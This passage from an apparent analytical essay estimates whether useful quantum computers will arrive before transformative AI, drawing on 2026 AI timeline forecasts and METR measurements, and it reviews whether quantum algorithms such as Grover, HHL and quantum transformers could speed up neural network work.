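| 2. Hundreds of logical qubits under continuous correction | 2029–2038 | 2032 |
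| 3. Factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number within 24 hours | 2033–2060 | 2043 |
| 4. A machine useful for AI | no earlier than about 2029, with no upper end | none |

The range for level two starts at IBM's date, because large engineering projects rarely finish early, and the middle estimate allows for a three-year delay. The late end covers the possibility that errors are harder to correct in machines with tens of thousands of qubits than in machines with a hundred. For example, a code designed for scattered failures could not correct an event that damages many qubits at once.

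For level three, the ranges correspond to about a 20% chance by 2035, 40% by 2040 and 65% by 2050. These estimates are slightly higher than Gershteyn and Alber's, mainly because of the 2026 drop in requirements and the results on Helios. They are lower than the expert survey's figures taken literally, because enthusiasts are overrepresented in the survey and its 2019 edition was already similarly optimistic about 2035. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, a co-author of the Proctor benchmark, said of the Helios record that a scaled-up version could become useful with "less than a million physical qubits". That is a feasible size, but about 10,000 times the size of Helios.

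Level four has no middle estimate because its date depends on the task as well as the machine. It could arrive at the same time as level two, or never, if nobody finds a use for which quantum computers beat classical chips.

The code-breaking date is a poor way to fill this gap, partly because it has the most research behind it. Specialists have spent three decades reducing the resources needed for one calculation, which is why the requirements in the table fall. No AI task has had anything like that attention, so the requirements for AI tasks could be far higher today and could also fall faster once people start working on them.

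Different tasks also favour different hardware. Proctor and colleagues find that computing an energy level of FeMoco, the iron and molybdenum cluster that helps bacteria turn nitrogen into ammonia, takes a program about as large as one for factoring a 2,048-bit number. Yet *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives a main estimate of 6,808 qubits and 23.6 hours for a version of the FeMoco problem. The hardware of a cat qubit suppresses one of the two main kinds of error, so cat qubits need much less error correction if engineers can make them as good as the design assumes. Such a machine could do useful chemistry well before a more conventional one breaks RSA encryption.

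A code-breaker also needs only one machine and one answer, and would still succeed if that answer took a day. A component of an AI system would have to answer repeatedly, fast and cheaply enough to be worth calling, and widely used AI would need many copies of it. These requirements push level four later than level three. Secrecy would make the gap look smaller to the public, because a government that could break RSA would have strong reasons to hide it, and the first public demonstration might come years after the first working machine.

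## Estimating whether transformative AI comes first

Forecasts for advanced AI range from next year to the second half of the century, a wider spread than for a code-breaking quantum computer, and most are for milestones other than transformative AI. If the early forecasts are right, transformative AI will very probably arrive before such a quantum computer, but if the late ones are right, the two are about equally likely to come first.

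### The short forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its Automated Coder milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The company reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. A third milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

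The group's dates moved much earlier during 2026. At the start of the year, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought these forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The late ends of their ranges were much further apart, although all three use the same model. Kokotajlo was 90% confident of an Automated Coder by April 2030, Halstead by 2050 and Lifland by 2070.

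A simplified version of the August model shows where such dates come from. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers at leading companies twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. If AI made engineers only 1.3 times as fast, the milestone would come nine months later. If the doubling time were ten months, it would come 21 months later. The growth rate therefore affects the date more than today's speed-up does, and it is also harder to measure.

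The group updated its forecasts again in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that they all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and that they give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Their main evidence came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had examined Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's result as showing that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under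 4%.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. Several simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues also put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The extrapolations agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than it looks because they use overlapping data from one company.

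METR's public measurements are easier to examine. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, gives the tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a largely software-based set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

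Forecasting a date from time horizons requires choosing a target horizon. In April, Kokotajlo guessed that an Automated Coder would need a one-year horizon at 80% reliability. METR's figure for Anthropic's Mythos preview in May was just over three hours at that reliability. Reaching one working year (2,000 hours) from there would take a little over nine doublings, or until about early 2029. A three-year target would add only six months. Measurement errors also change the date little. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of growth. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

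A more serious doubt is that equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI, so the tenfold jump from three minutes to 30 was much easier than the tenfold jump from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth therefore reflects little gain in ability. Beyond 30 minutes, tasks do get steadily harder as they get longer, which makes the recent growth more meaningful.

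Unlike much other work, software tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment that METR included. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The newest models did reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from clearly below it a year before.

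A Superhuman AI Researcher would automate a single occupation, so it counts as a near-transformative milestone only if it quickly builds AI that can do everyone else's job. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is much closer to transformative AI, since it could automate all white-collar work, and it is probably the best of these proxies for the capability that makes AI transformative. But firms would still have to deploy it, and factories and hospitals would still need physical labor. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon improve itself, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Someone can accept the first claim and still expect transformation to take decades.

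### The longer forecasts

The largest recent set of longer forecasts is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had a median of 2047.

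These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the panel's overall median is later than 2050.

However, the same panel expects AI to have very large effects sooner than its AGI dates suggest. On a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or higher by 2040. Level 9 is close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, and 35% is well above the roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. The most likely explanation is that this definition of AGI is demanding. A system could fall short in a few occupations, or fail to convince half the panel, and still transform the economy. The panel's AGI dates are therefore probably too late to use for transformative AI.

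Forecasters can expect longer timelines even if benchmark progress doesn't slow. In a review of a survey of AI predictions for 2025, the research group Epoch AI contrasted Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree largely about how much benchmarks reveal. Extrapolating AI's economic impact instead suggests that remote work will be fully automated in about a decade, or later if growth slows as it usually does. On this view, even AI researchers who work a hundred times faster would have to wait for experiments to run and for data from the rest of the economy.

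Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, applies a similar argument to METR's findings about Anthropic. The findings concern the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that is superhuman at every job, and the findings contain no evidence on it. Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which could explain a good part of the acceleration.

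In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. The baseline in OpenAI's question was an older model, GPT-5.2, so the answer understates the gain over having no AI. But it's hard to see how that could explain the gap between 1.3 and even 7.

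These objections weaken the case for a runaway feedback loop more than they weaken the 2027 dates for AI research. One of Lifland and colleagues' extrapolations continues the recent pace with no further acceleration and still reaches a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. If much of that pace came from extra computing power, it will last only as long as companies can keep buying more.

Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had predicted the slowest progress, followed by the public, while AI experts did somewhat better. In a 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI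 published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. The institute's panel also underestimated progress, expecting the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours when METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

A good short-term record is only modest evidence about long timelines, though. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 did no better at predicting 2025 than people who expected it later. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. So the case for expecting advanced AI capabilities early is much stronger than the case for expecting AI to transform the world early. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five groups of forecasters it reviewed had shortened their estimates, and that none was especially reliable.

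### Combining two uncertain dates

It is tempting to compare the medians and declare whichever is earlier the winner, but this throws away the chance that AI is late and quantum hardware is early. To include it, divide the future into periods. For each period, multiply the chance that transformative AI arrives in it by the chance that the quantum hardware already exists by then, and add up the results:

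P(quantum first) = Σ P(AI arrives in period i) × P(hardware already exists when AI arrives in period i)

The example below takes the hardware to be a code-breaking quantum computer and assumes a 10% chance that one exists by the end of 2030, 38% by 2036 and 60% by 2041. If AI arrives after 2041, the assumed chance that the machine already exists averages 80%. The 38% and 60% are roughly the midpoints of the ranges in Mosca and Piani's expert survey, and the other two figures are guesses. AI can arrive at any point in a period, so the calculation averages the hardware chances at the period's start and end. For 2031 to 2036, for example, the average of 10% and 38% is 24%.

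The estimate uses two assumed AI timelines. The short one, a more cautious version of the AI Futures Project's view, has a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2036 and 95% by 2041. The long one has 15%, 40% and 55% for the same years, which is somewhat faster than the expert panel's forecasts.

| AI arrives | Hardware already exists | Short timeline: chance of arrival | Short timeline: quantum first | Long timeline: chance of arrival | Long timeline: quantum first |
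|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 5% | 60% | 3.0% | 15% | 0.75% |
| 2031–2036 | 24% | 25% | 6.0% | 25% | 6.0% |
| 2037–2041 | 49% | 10% | 4.9% | 15% | 7.35% |
| After 2041 | 80% | 5% | 4.0% | 45% | 36.0% |
| Total | | 100% | about 18% | 100% | about 50% |

The periods are long, so averaging over them affects the results. The short timeline would give 10% if AI always arrived at the start of each of the first three periods, and 26% if it always arrived at the end. The long timeline would give 44% and 56%. The AI Futures Project's dates cluster in 2027 and 2028, when a code-breaking machine is very unlikely, so the 3% in the first row is too high for anyone who accepts those dates.

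The last row also depends on the assumption that the long timeline's 45% after 2041 covers only futures in which transformative AI eventually arrives. If 10 of those 45 percentage points belong to futures in which it never arrives, the total falls from 50% to 42%, because those futures don't count as the hardware coming first.

If the quantum computer must arrive at least two years before transformative AI, the totals fall to about 13% and 45%. These figures use the hardware chances from two years earlier.

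A more cautious hardware forecast than the survey's, with 20% by 2035 and 40% by 2040, implies about a 3% chance that the hardware exists by 2030, 24% by 2036, 43% by 2041, and perhaps 70% averaged over later arrivals of transformative AI. The chance that the hardware comes before transformative AI is then 11% on the short timeline and 40% on the long one. Putting 70% on the short timeline and 30% on the long one, which seems reasonable given the forecasters' recent record, gives about 20%.

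These figures are upper bounds if AI needs a larger quantum computer than code-breaking does, but they could be too low if someone finds an important use in AI for a smaller one.

In the table, most futures in which quantum computing comes first leave at least another decade to prepare. On the long timeline, 36 of the 50 percentage points of quantum-first probability come from futures in which transformative AI arrives after 2041. Even on the short timeline, half of the quantum-first probability comes from arrivals after 2036.

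### When AI helps to build quantum computers

AI already helps quantum researchers, so the two dates are not independent, although the calculation so far treats them as if they were. The exact formula uses the chance that hardware exists by a given date *if transformative AI arrives on that date*. If AI becomes transformative in 2030, quantum engineers will have had very capable AI assistants in 2028 and 2029, so they are more likely to finish by 2030 than an ordinary hardware forecast implies.

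Error decoding is one place where AI helps. In 2024 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaQubit, a neural network trained to infer errors from a machine's syndrome measurements, made about 30% fewer mistakes than a fast standard method, although it was too slow to keep up with a superconducting chip. A better decoder lets a machine tolerate worse qubits, which has the same effect as raising the error threshold. For example, Sevilla and Riedel's formula implies that raising the threshold from 1% to 1.25% would cut the physical qubits needed for each logical qubit from about 2,600 to 2,170, given a physical error rate of 0.001 and a target of 10⁻¹⁵. That reduction is equivalent to about a quarter of a doubling in qubit count, or three to eight months of progress if counts double every 1 to 2.5 years.

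AI can also redesign the calculation. AlphaTensor-Quantum, another DeepMind system, searches for ways to run the same program with fewer of the operations that take a lot of resources on error-corrected machines. AI is also suited to searching for better error-correcting codes because, as with circuit design, a computer can score each candidate, so the AI can try many of them without waiting for a laboratory.

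The most striking example so far is a new quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems. Anthropic published it on November 30, 2026, and *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company's unreleased Claude models found it. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. The most efficient of these encryption schemes use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which the attack exploits.

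For a lattice of fixed rank, the number of steps grows quasi-polynomially, as n^O(log n), where n measures the size of the algebraic structure. Ignoring constants, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰ for n = 1,024, while an exponential 2ⁿ would be 2¹⁰²⁴. On the day of the announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that such problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers in principle, but that the constants apparently made the attack impractical even on a machine that could break RSA. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes an update from Aaronson that the number of steps also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, so a great deal depends on whether anyone can reduce that growth.

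CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack takes vastly more computation against current lattice standards than the best earlier attacks, and called its scale "galactic". The attack therefore doesn't bring a useful quantum computer any closer. It also doesn't change what the first code-breaking quantum computer has to do, because a far smaller machine could break today's RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. The result matters to whether transformative AI comes first because an AI has discovered an important quantum algorithm, and a later AI might discover one that makes a smaller quantum computer useful.

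How much this changes the estimate depends on how much of the remaining work is physical. Suppose design, software and data analysis take half the time needed to build a useful quantum computer, and making, cooling and testing the hardware take the rest. If AI makes the design, software and analysis ten times faster, the whole project takes 55% as long. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take half as long as it would without AI.

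Assuming that progress doubles in speed from 2027 onward is therefore generous. Eight years of progress would fit into the four years to the end of 2030, raising the survey-based chance of having the hardware by then from 10% to about 29%. Averaged over the period, the chance that the hardware is ready when transformative AI arrives would rise from 5% to 14%. On the short timeline, this change alone raises the total from 18% to about 24%.

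Such adjustments arguably make little difference. An AI that could build a large quantum computer quickly would have to be excellent at physics, engineering and project management. An AI that good could also transform many other industries, so it would already be transformative when the quantum computer arrived, even if it brought the hardware forward by decades.

The argument works for dramatic accelerations. If AI brings a quantum computer forward from 2045 to 2030, it has compressed some 15 years of difficult engineering into two or three, and it is hard to imagine it doing so for quantum computers alone. The argument is weaker when AI's help is modest or narrow. AlphaQubit, for example, only decodes errors, and nobody would call it transformative. Dozens of such tools could bring a quantum computer forward by a few years even if none of them could do broader work, such as running a company.

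The argument also has a gap because AI's abilities are uneven. Current models are strongest on problems with checkable answers and weaker on judgment, and quantum algorithms can be checked. AI could therefore reduce the size of the quantum computer required well before it could manage a laboratory. Human researchers cut the estimated number of qubits needed for factoring twentyfold between 2019 and 2025. If AI cut the *Pinnacle* estimate of 400,000 qubits by another factor of ten, hardware would need 3.3 fewer doublings, saving three to eight years of growth.

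That would matter a good deal on the long timeline, but it probably comes too late on the short one. Going from about 1,200 physical qubits to 40,000 still takes five doublings. At the fastest assumed rate, this would take until 2031, and engineers must then make all the qubits work together. On the short timeline, transformative AI is more likely than not to have arrived by 2031.

The argument also depends on whether "transformative" refers to what an AI can do or to what it has already done. Suppose a classical AI that outperforms every expert appears in 2029, helps engineers finish a quantum computer in 2032, and has transformed the economy by 2036. Someone who dates transformative AI by its effects would conclude that quantum computing came first, even though the AI that caused the transition was classical and predated the quantum computer. For alignment research, the useful date is when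 the AI becomes capable of causing the transition.

### What a slowdown in AI would change

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, though its forecasters want such a slowdown, first through an industry-wide pause and then through an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and notes that collective action by companies or governments would push the dates back further.

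A long pause in AI development would do more to change the order than any help AI is likely to give quantum engineers. Suppose a pause delays every arrival date in the short timeline by five years while quantum research continues at its normal pace. The 60% chance that fell between 2027 and 2030 then falls between 2032 and 2035, when the survey-based chance of having the hardware averages about 24%. Shifting the later periods in the same way raises the total chance that the hardware comes first from 18% to about 37%, or from 11% to about 25% with the cautious hardware forecast. Each year of delay adds roughly three or four percentage points, so a pause of a few months would have little effect.

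The effect of a pause would depend on its terms. A pause that only some countries observed would delay the first transformative AI by less than its official length. A pause that kept scientists from using frontier models would slow quantum research a little, because engineers would lose their best AI assistants. A limit on conventional AI chips could make quantum computers more attractive to anyone seeking more computing power, unless the agreement covered quantum computers too.

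Other causes of delay, such as a war that disrupted chip manufacturing or a financial crash that cut investment in speculative technology, would slow both AI and quantum companies. If both dates slipped by the same amount, the order would stay the same. But a crash would probably delay AI more, because AI progress depends on enormous private spending that has to keep growing, while quantum research is smaller and gets a fair share of its money from governments. A crash would so raise the quantum-first probability somewhat, as a mild pause would.

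### Quantum successors to a classical AI

Someone who cares about how AI turns out in the long run might object that asking which comes first is too narrow, because the first transformative AI could be wholly classical while its successors may not be. On the short timeline, this possibility is quite likely to matter in practice, since a useful quantum computer could follow within a few years, and an AI that outperforms every physicist would be well placed to find uses for it.

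The objection is right about what could happen, but it implies less work for today's researchers than it seems to. Between the first transformative AI and its quantum successor, there would be AI systems able to do expert-level research, including alignment research. They would have information that nobody has now about what the quantum component was for and how the surrounding system worked. A year of their work on the problem would probably be worth more than a year of human work in 2027.

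The case for planning for quantum computing is stronger if the transition to transformative AI is slow. If AI transforms the economy over 20 years, with people still doing much of the research and making the decisions, AI systems could gain a quantum component halfway through, and human alignment researchers would have to deal with it. If the transition is fast, Mowshowitz's "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, may come before any useful quantum computer does. Whether a quantum successor is safe would then depend mostly on whether the classical AI that designed it was aligned.

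## Checking whether quantum algorithms speed up the work AI systems do

To estimate when quantum computers could be useful for AI, we need to know what they would do. Researchers have proposed several families of quantum algorithms for AI. On a perfect quantum computer, some would be far faster than classical methods, but only under conditions that today's large neural networks mostly don't meet.

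### What a neural network computes

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a table of learned numbers (the weights), then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. In a transformer, the design behind large language models, each list represents a token (a word or part of a word), and some layers also compare tokens with one another. Most of the computation is multiplication by dense matrices, which are tables with few zeros.

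A network with P weights does about 2P operations to process one token, since each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as many, or 6P, because after each prediction the computer also works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. These rates of change form the gradient, which training uses to repeatedly adjust every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

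Each of these operations is simple. Training takes a lot of computation because there are so many of them, and because it turns 10 trillion tokens into 100 billion weights. Factoring, by contrast, takes in a single number and returns its factors.

Five questions help to judge whether a quantum algorithm would speed up this kind of work:

1. Do AI systems need the task, and how much of their work is it?
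2. How does the data get into the quantum computer?
3. How does the answer get out?
4. What is the best classical method for the same task?
5. Has someone proved the gain, measured it or only conjectured it?

The first question matters because a task's share of computing time limits how much speeding it up can save. If a task takes up 10% of a system's computing time, making it instantaneous saves only 10%. The second and third matter because many papers count only the steps between loading the data and reading the answer. An end-to-end advantage is one that remains after also counting loading, reading, error correction and repeated runs.

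### Grover's algorithm and search

Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm finds one marked item among N possibilities in about √N steps. A classical computer with no clues about which item is marked has to check about half the possibilities on average. The algorithm starts with an amplitude of 1/√N on every possibility and then repeats two operations. The first flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude. The second replaces each amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average of all the amplitudes.

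With four possibilities, every amplitude starts at 1/2. Flipping the sign of the fourth gives 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, which average 1/4. The second operation turns the first three into 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0 and the fourth into 2 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 1. One round therefore finds the item with certainty, while a classical search takes more than two checks on average. With a million possibilities, the quantum search takes about 785 rounds.

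Mathematicians have proved this gain, and have also proved that no quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list in fewer than roughly √N steps. Sevilla therefore treated Grover's algorithm as the worst case for AI, assuming it would give a quadratic speedup to almost any search that can run in parallel. This overestimates the speedup, because if the N items are records in a database, loading them takes N steps, more than the search saves. The algorithm suits only problems where the computer can generate each candidate and check it by calculation, such as testing whether a proof is valid.

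The best classical methods also rarely search blindly. Training a network is a search for good weights, but the gradient gives a direction to move in, so nobody tries settings at random. Even if each of 100 billion weights could take only two values, there would be 2^(100 billion) settings, and a quantum search that reduced the number of steps to the square root of that would still need about 2^(50 billion).

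A more realistic use would combine quantum search with a language model. Language models can solve hard problems by producing many attempts and using a checker to pick one that works. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, this takes about 10,000 attempts on average. Amplitude amplification, a generalisation of Grover's algorithm, would take about 80 rounds. AI systems do need this task, and the answer is short. However, each round would have to run the whole language model and the checker as a quantum circuit, which would require hundreds of billions of error-corrected arithmetic operations for every token. The rounds also have to run one after another, whereas 10,000 chips could make the classical attempts in parallel.

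### Linear equations and quantum memory

In 2008 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd found an algorithm, now known as HHL, that seemed to offer much more than a quadratic speedup. It solves linear equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a known N-by-N table of numbers, b is a known list of N numbers and x is the list to be found. A classical computer needs at least N steps just to write x down, while the number of steps in HHL grows only with a power of log N.

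HHL stores b as amplitudes, so 40 qubits can hold a list of about a trillion numbers. If HHL can handle the matrix A directly, A has special directions in which it only stretches a list, each by its own factor λ. Solving the equations means dividing the part of b in each direction by that direction's λ. For example, if A stretches one direction by 2 and another by 4, and b has a component of 4 in each, then x has components of 2 and 1.

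To do this division, HHL runs a quantum process governed by A, in which the phase of each component rotates at a speed set by its λ. A routine called phase estimation stores these speeds as numbers in extra qubits. The computer then rotates one more qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is proportional to 1/λ. Because the qubits are in superposition, these steps act on every component at once. The computer then undoes the phase estimation and measures the rotated qubit. If the result is 1, the amplitudes of the remaining qubits are proportional to x.

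Scott Aaronson's 2015 essay *Read the Fine Print* set out four conditions for an exponential speedup. The computer must load b quickly. It must also apply A quickly, which usually means that A is mostly zeros or has a simple formula. The ratio of A's largest stretch to its smallest, called the condition number κ, must be small, because the running time grows with it. If κ and N are both a million, the speedup disappears. Finally, the user must accept a quantum state instead of the list x. Measuring that state gives one random position in the list, so reading all N entries takes at least N runs. The user can quickly get only a summary, such as an average or a few of the largest entries.

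Training a neural network mostly doesn't meet these conditions. Its matrices are dense, its data is large and irregular, and the useful output is the full list of weights. Training also rarely involves solving linear equations, although some methods do this.

The usual proposal for the loading problem is quantum random-access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer look up many addresses in superposition, but nobody has built one of useful size. Most of an ordinary memory sits idle when it fetches a number, whereas a lookup over a billion addresses in superposition involves the hardware for all billion, and a stray error in that hardware can spoil the result. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, argue that the classical processors needed to keep a QRAM working could often solve the original problem themselves.

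Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran HHL on error-corrected logical qubits, though without establishing fault tolerance for the whole computation. Running HHL on machines with about 100 physical qubits tests the hardware but gives no evidence about its speed on large problems.

### How Tang matched a quantum algorithm classically

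In March 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm that seemed to meet all of Aaronson's conditions. It recommends products based on a table of ratings with m users and n products. It assumes that users fall into a few taste groups, so that a table built from k basic patterns fits the ratings well. It outputs a single recommendation, so there is no readout problem. Its running time grows with log(mn), and the best classical methods then known were exponentially slower, according to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024).

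Ewin Tang set out to prove that no classical algorithm could match Kerenidis and Prakash's quantum recommendation algorithm, but found one that did. *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) starts from the way Kerenidis and Prakash stored their data. Preparing a quantum state from an arbitrary list is slow, so they kept each user's ratings in a binary tree. Each leaf holds a squared rating, and each branch holds the sum of the leaves below it.

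The same tree lets a classical computer pick a product with probability proportional to its squared rating. If a user gave two products ratings of 3 and 4, the leaves hold 9 and 16 and the root holds 25. The computer goes left with probability 9/25 and right with probability 16/25. With a million products, this takes about 20 steps. Measuring a quantum state with amplitudes proportional to the ratings would produce exactly the same probabilities, so the quantum computer's input assumption already gives a classical computer a powerful tool. Tang's algorithm uses it as follows:

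1. Sample some of the users, favouring those with large ratings, and then some of the products. How many depends on k and the accuracy required, but not on m or n.
2. Use ordinary linear algebra to find the main patterns of taste in this small table.
3. Estimate by sampling how closely the current user's ratings match those of each sampled user.
4. Work out how to mix the sampled users' ratings to predict the current user's tastes, without writing out the full mixture.
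5. Draw a product from the mixture by rejection sampling: propose a product from one sampled user's ratings, then accept or reject it with a probability that corrects for the difference.

The running time again grows only with log(mn), which removes the quantum algorithm's exponential advantage. Tang acknowledged that the method was not practical. Its running time grew as k¹²/ε¹², where ε is the error, along with other factors. With 10 patterns and an error of 0.1, those two factors alone come to 10²⁴. The method also assumes that a shop already has a constant fraction of all possible ratings, which real shops don't. But Tang suspected that better analysis would shrink the exponents. Tang also proposed, as a general rule, that anyone who assumes fast loading for a quantum algorithm should allow fast sampling for the classical algorithm it is compared with.

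Finding such a classical match is called dequantisation. Other researchers soon dequantised algorithms for principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a data set, and for linear equations with few underlying patterns. Dequantisation does not work for the very large sparse matrices HHL was designed for. One can write any quantum computation as a problem with such a matrix, so a classical algorithm that matched HHL on all of these problems would erase every quantum speedup, including Shor's.

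*The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) settled how large a quantum advantage remains for dense matrices. The advantage depends on ρ, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, divided by the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. With a fixed condition number and accuracy, a quantum computer with QRAM needs about ρ lookups, and the best classical sampling methods need about ρ⁴. The paper proves that no classical sampling method can do substantially better in the worst case. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, found the main proof. The result is encouraging for quantum computing because, according to research the paper cites, quadratic speedups probably won't give a practical advantage on early error-corrected machines, but quartic ones might.

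However, the count leaves out the work of loading the matrix. The hardest matrices in the proof have about ρ² rows and ρ² columns, so about ρ⁴ entries, and at worst a classical computer reads them all. If ρ is 100, that is 100 million entries. A quantum computer would need only about 100 lookups, but someone would first have to load all 100 million entries into the QRAM. The quantum computer can therefore have an advantage only if it uses the same loaded matrix for many calculations.

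### Quantum transformers and quantum training

A trained network uses the same weights for every token. *Quantum linear algebra is all you need for Transformer architectures* (Naixu Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of linear algebra in quantum routines for the main parts of a transformer. It assumes that the trained weights are already available to the quantum circuit. The output is a quantum state, and measuring it gives a prediction.

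A rough calculation shows that reading the outputs can erase the whole gain from such a design. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, a classical chip does 100 million multiplications. If the weights looked like random numbers, ρ would be about 50, so a quantum computer might need only about 50 lookups. But the result is a quantum state, and reading all 10,000 outputs with a total error of about 1% would take roughly 10,000/0.01² = 100 million runs with simple measurements.

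The alternative is to pass the quantum state from layer to layer without reading it. But quantum operations are linear, so applying a nonlinear function to amplitudes generally takes several copies of the state. The no-cloning theorem prevents the computer from duplicating an existing copy, so it has to produce each one by rerunning the earlier layers. If each layer needs just two runs of the layer before it, a 100-layer network needs about 2¹⁰⁰ runs of the first layer. A useful quantum transformer would have to be shallow or avoid this growth by some method nobody has found.

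For training, Junyu Liu and colleagues proved a more direct result in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (2024). Under certain conditions, a quantum computer could carry out gradient descent in a time that grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. The network must be sparse, and small disturbances must die out during training. They tested classical networks with 7 million to 103 million weights and found that a quantum gain was possible early in training, after they had removed most of the weights. But the quantum running time also grows with the square of the number of training steps, so 100,000 steps contribute a factor of 10 billion. The trained weights must also be read out as classical numbers, so the proposal relies on having few of them. No one has run either algorithm at a size where it could compete with a graphics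 chip.

### Trainable quantum circuits

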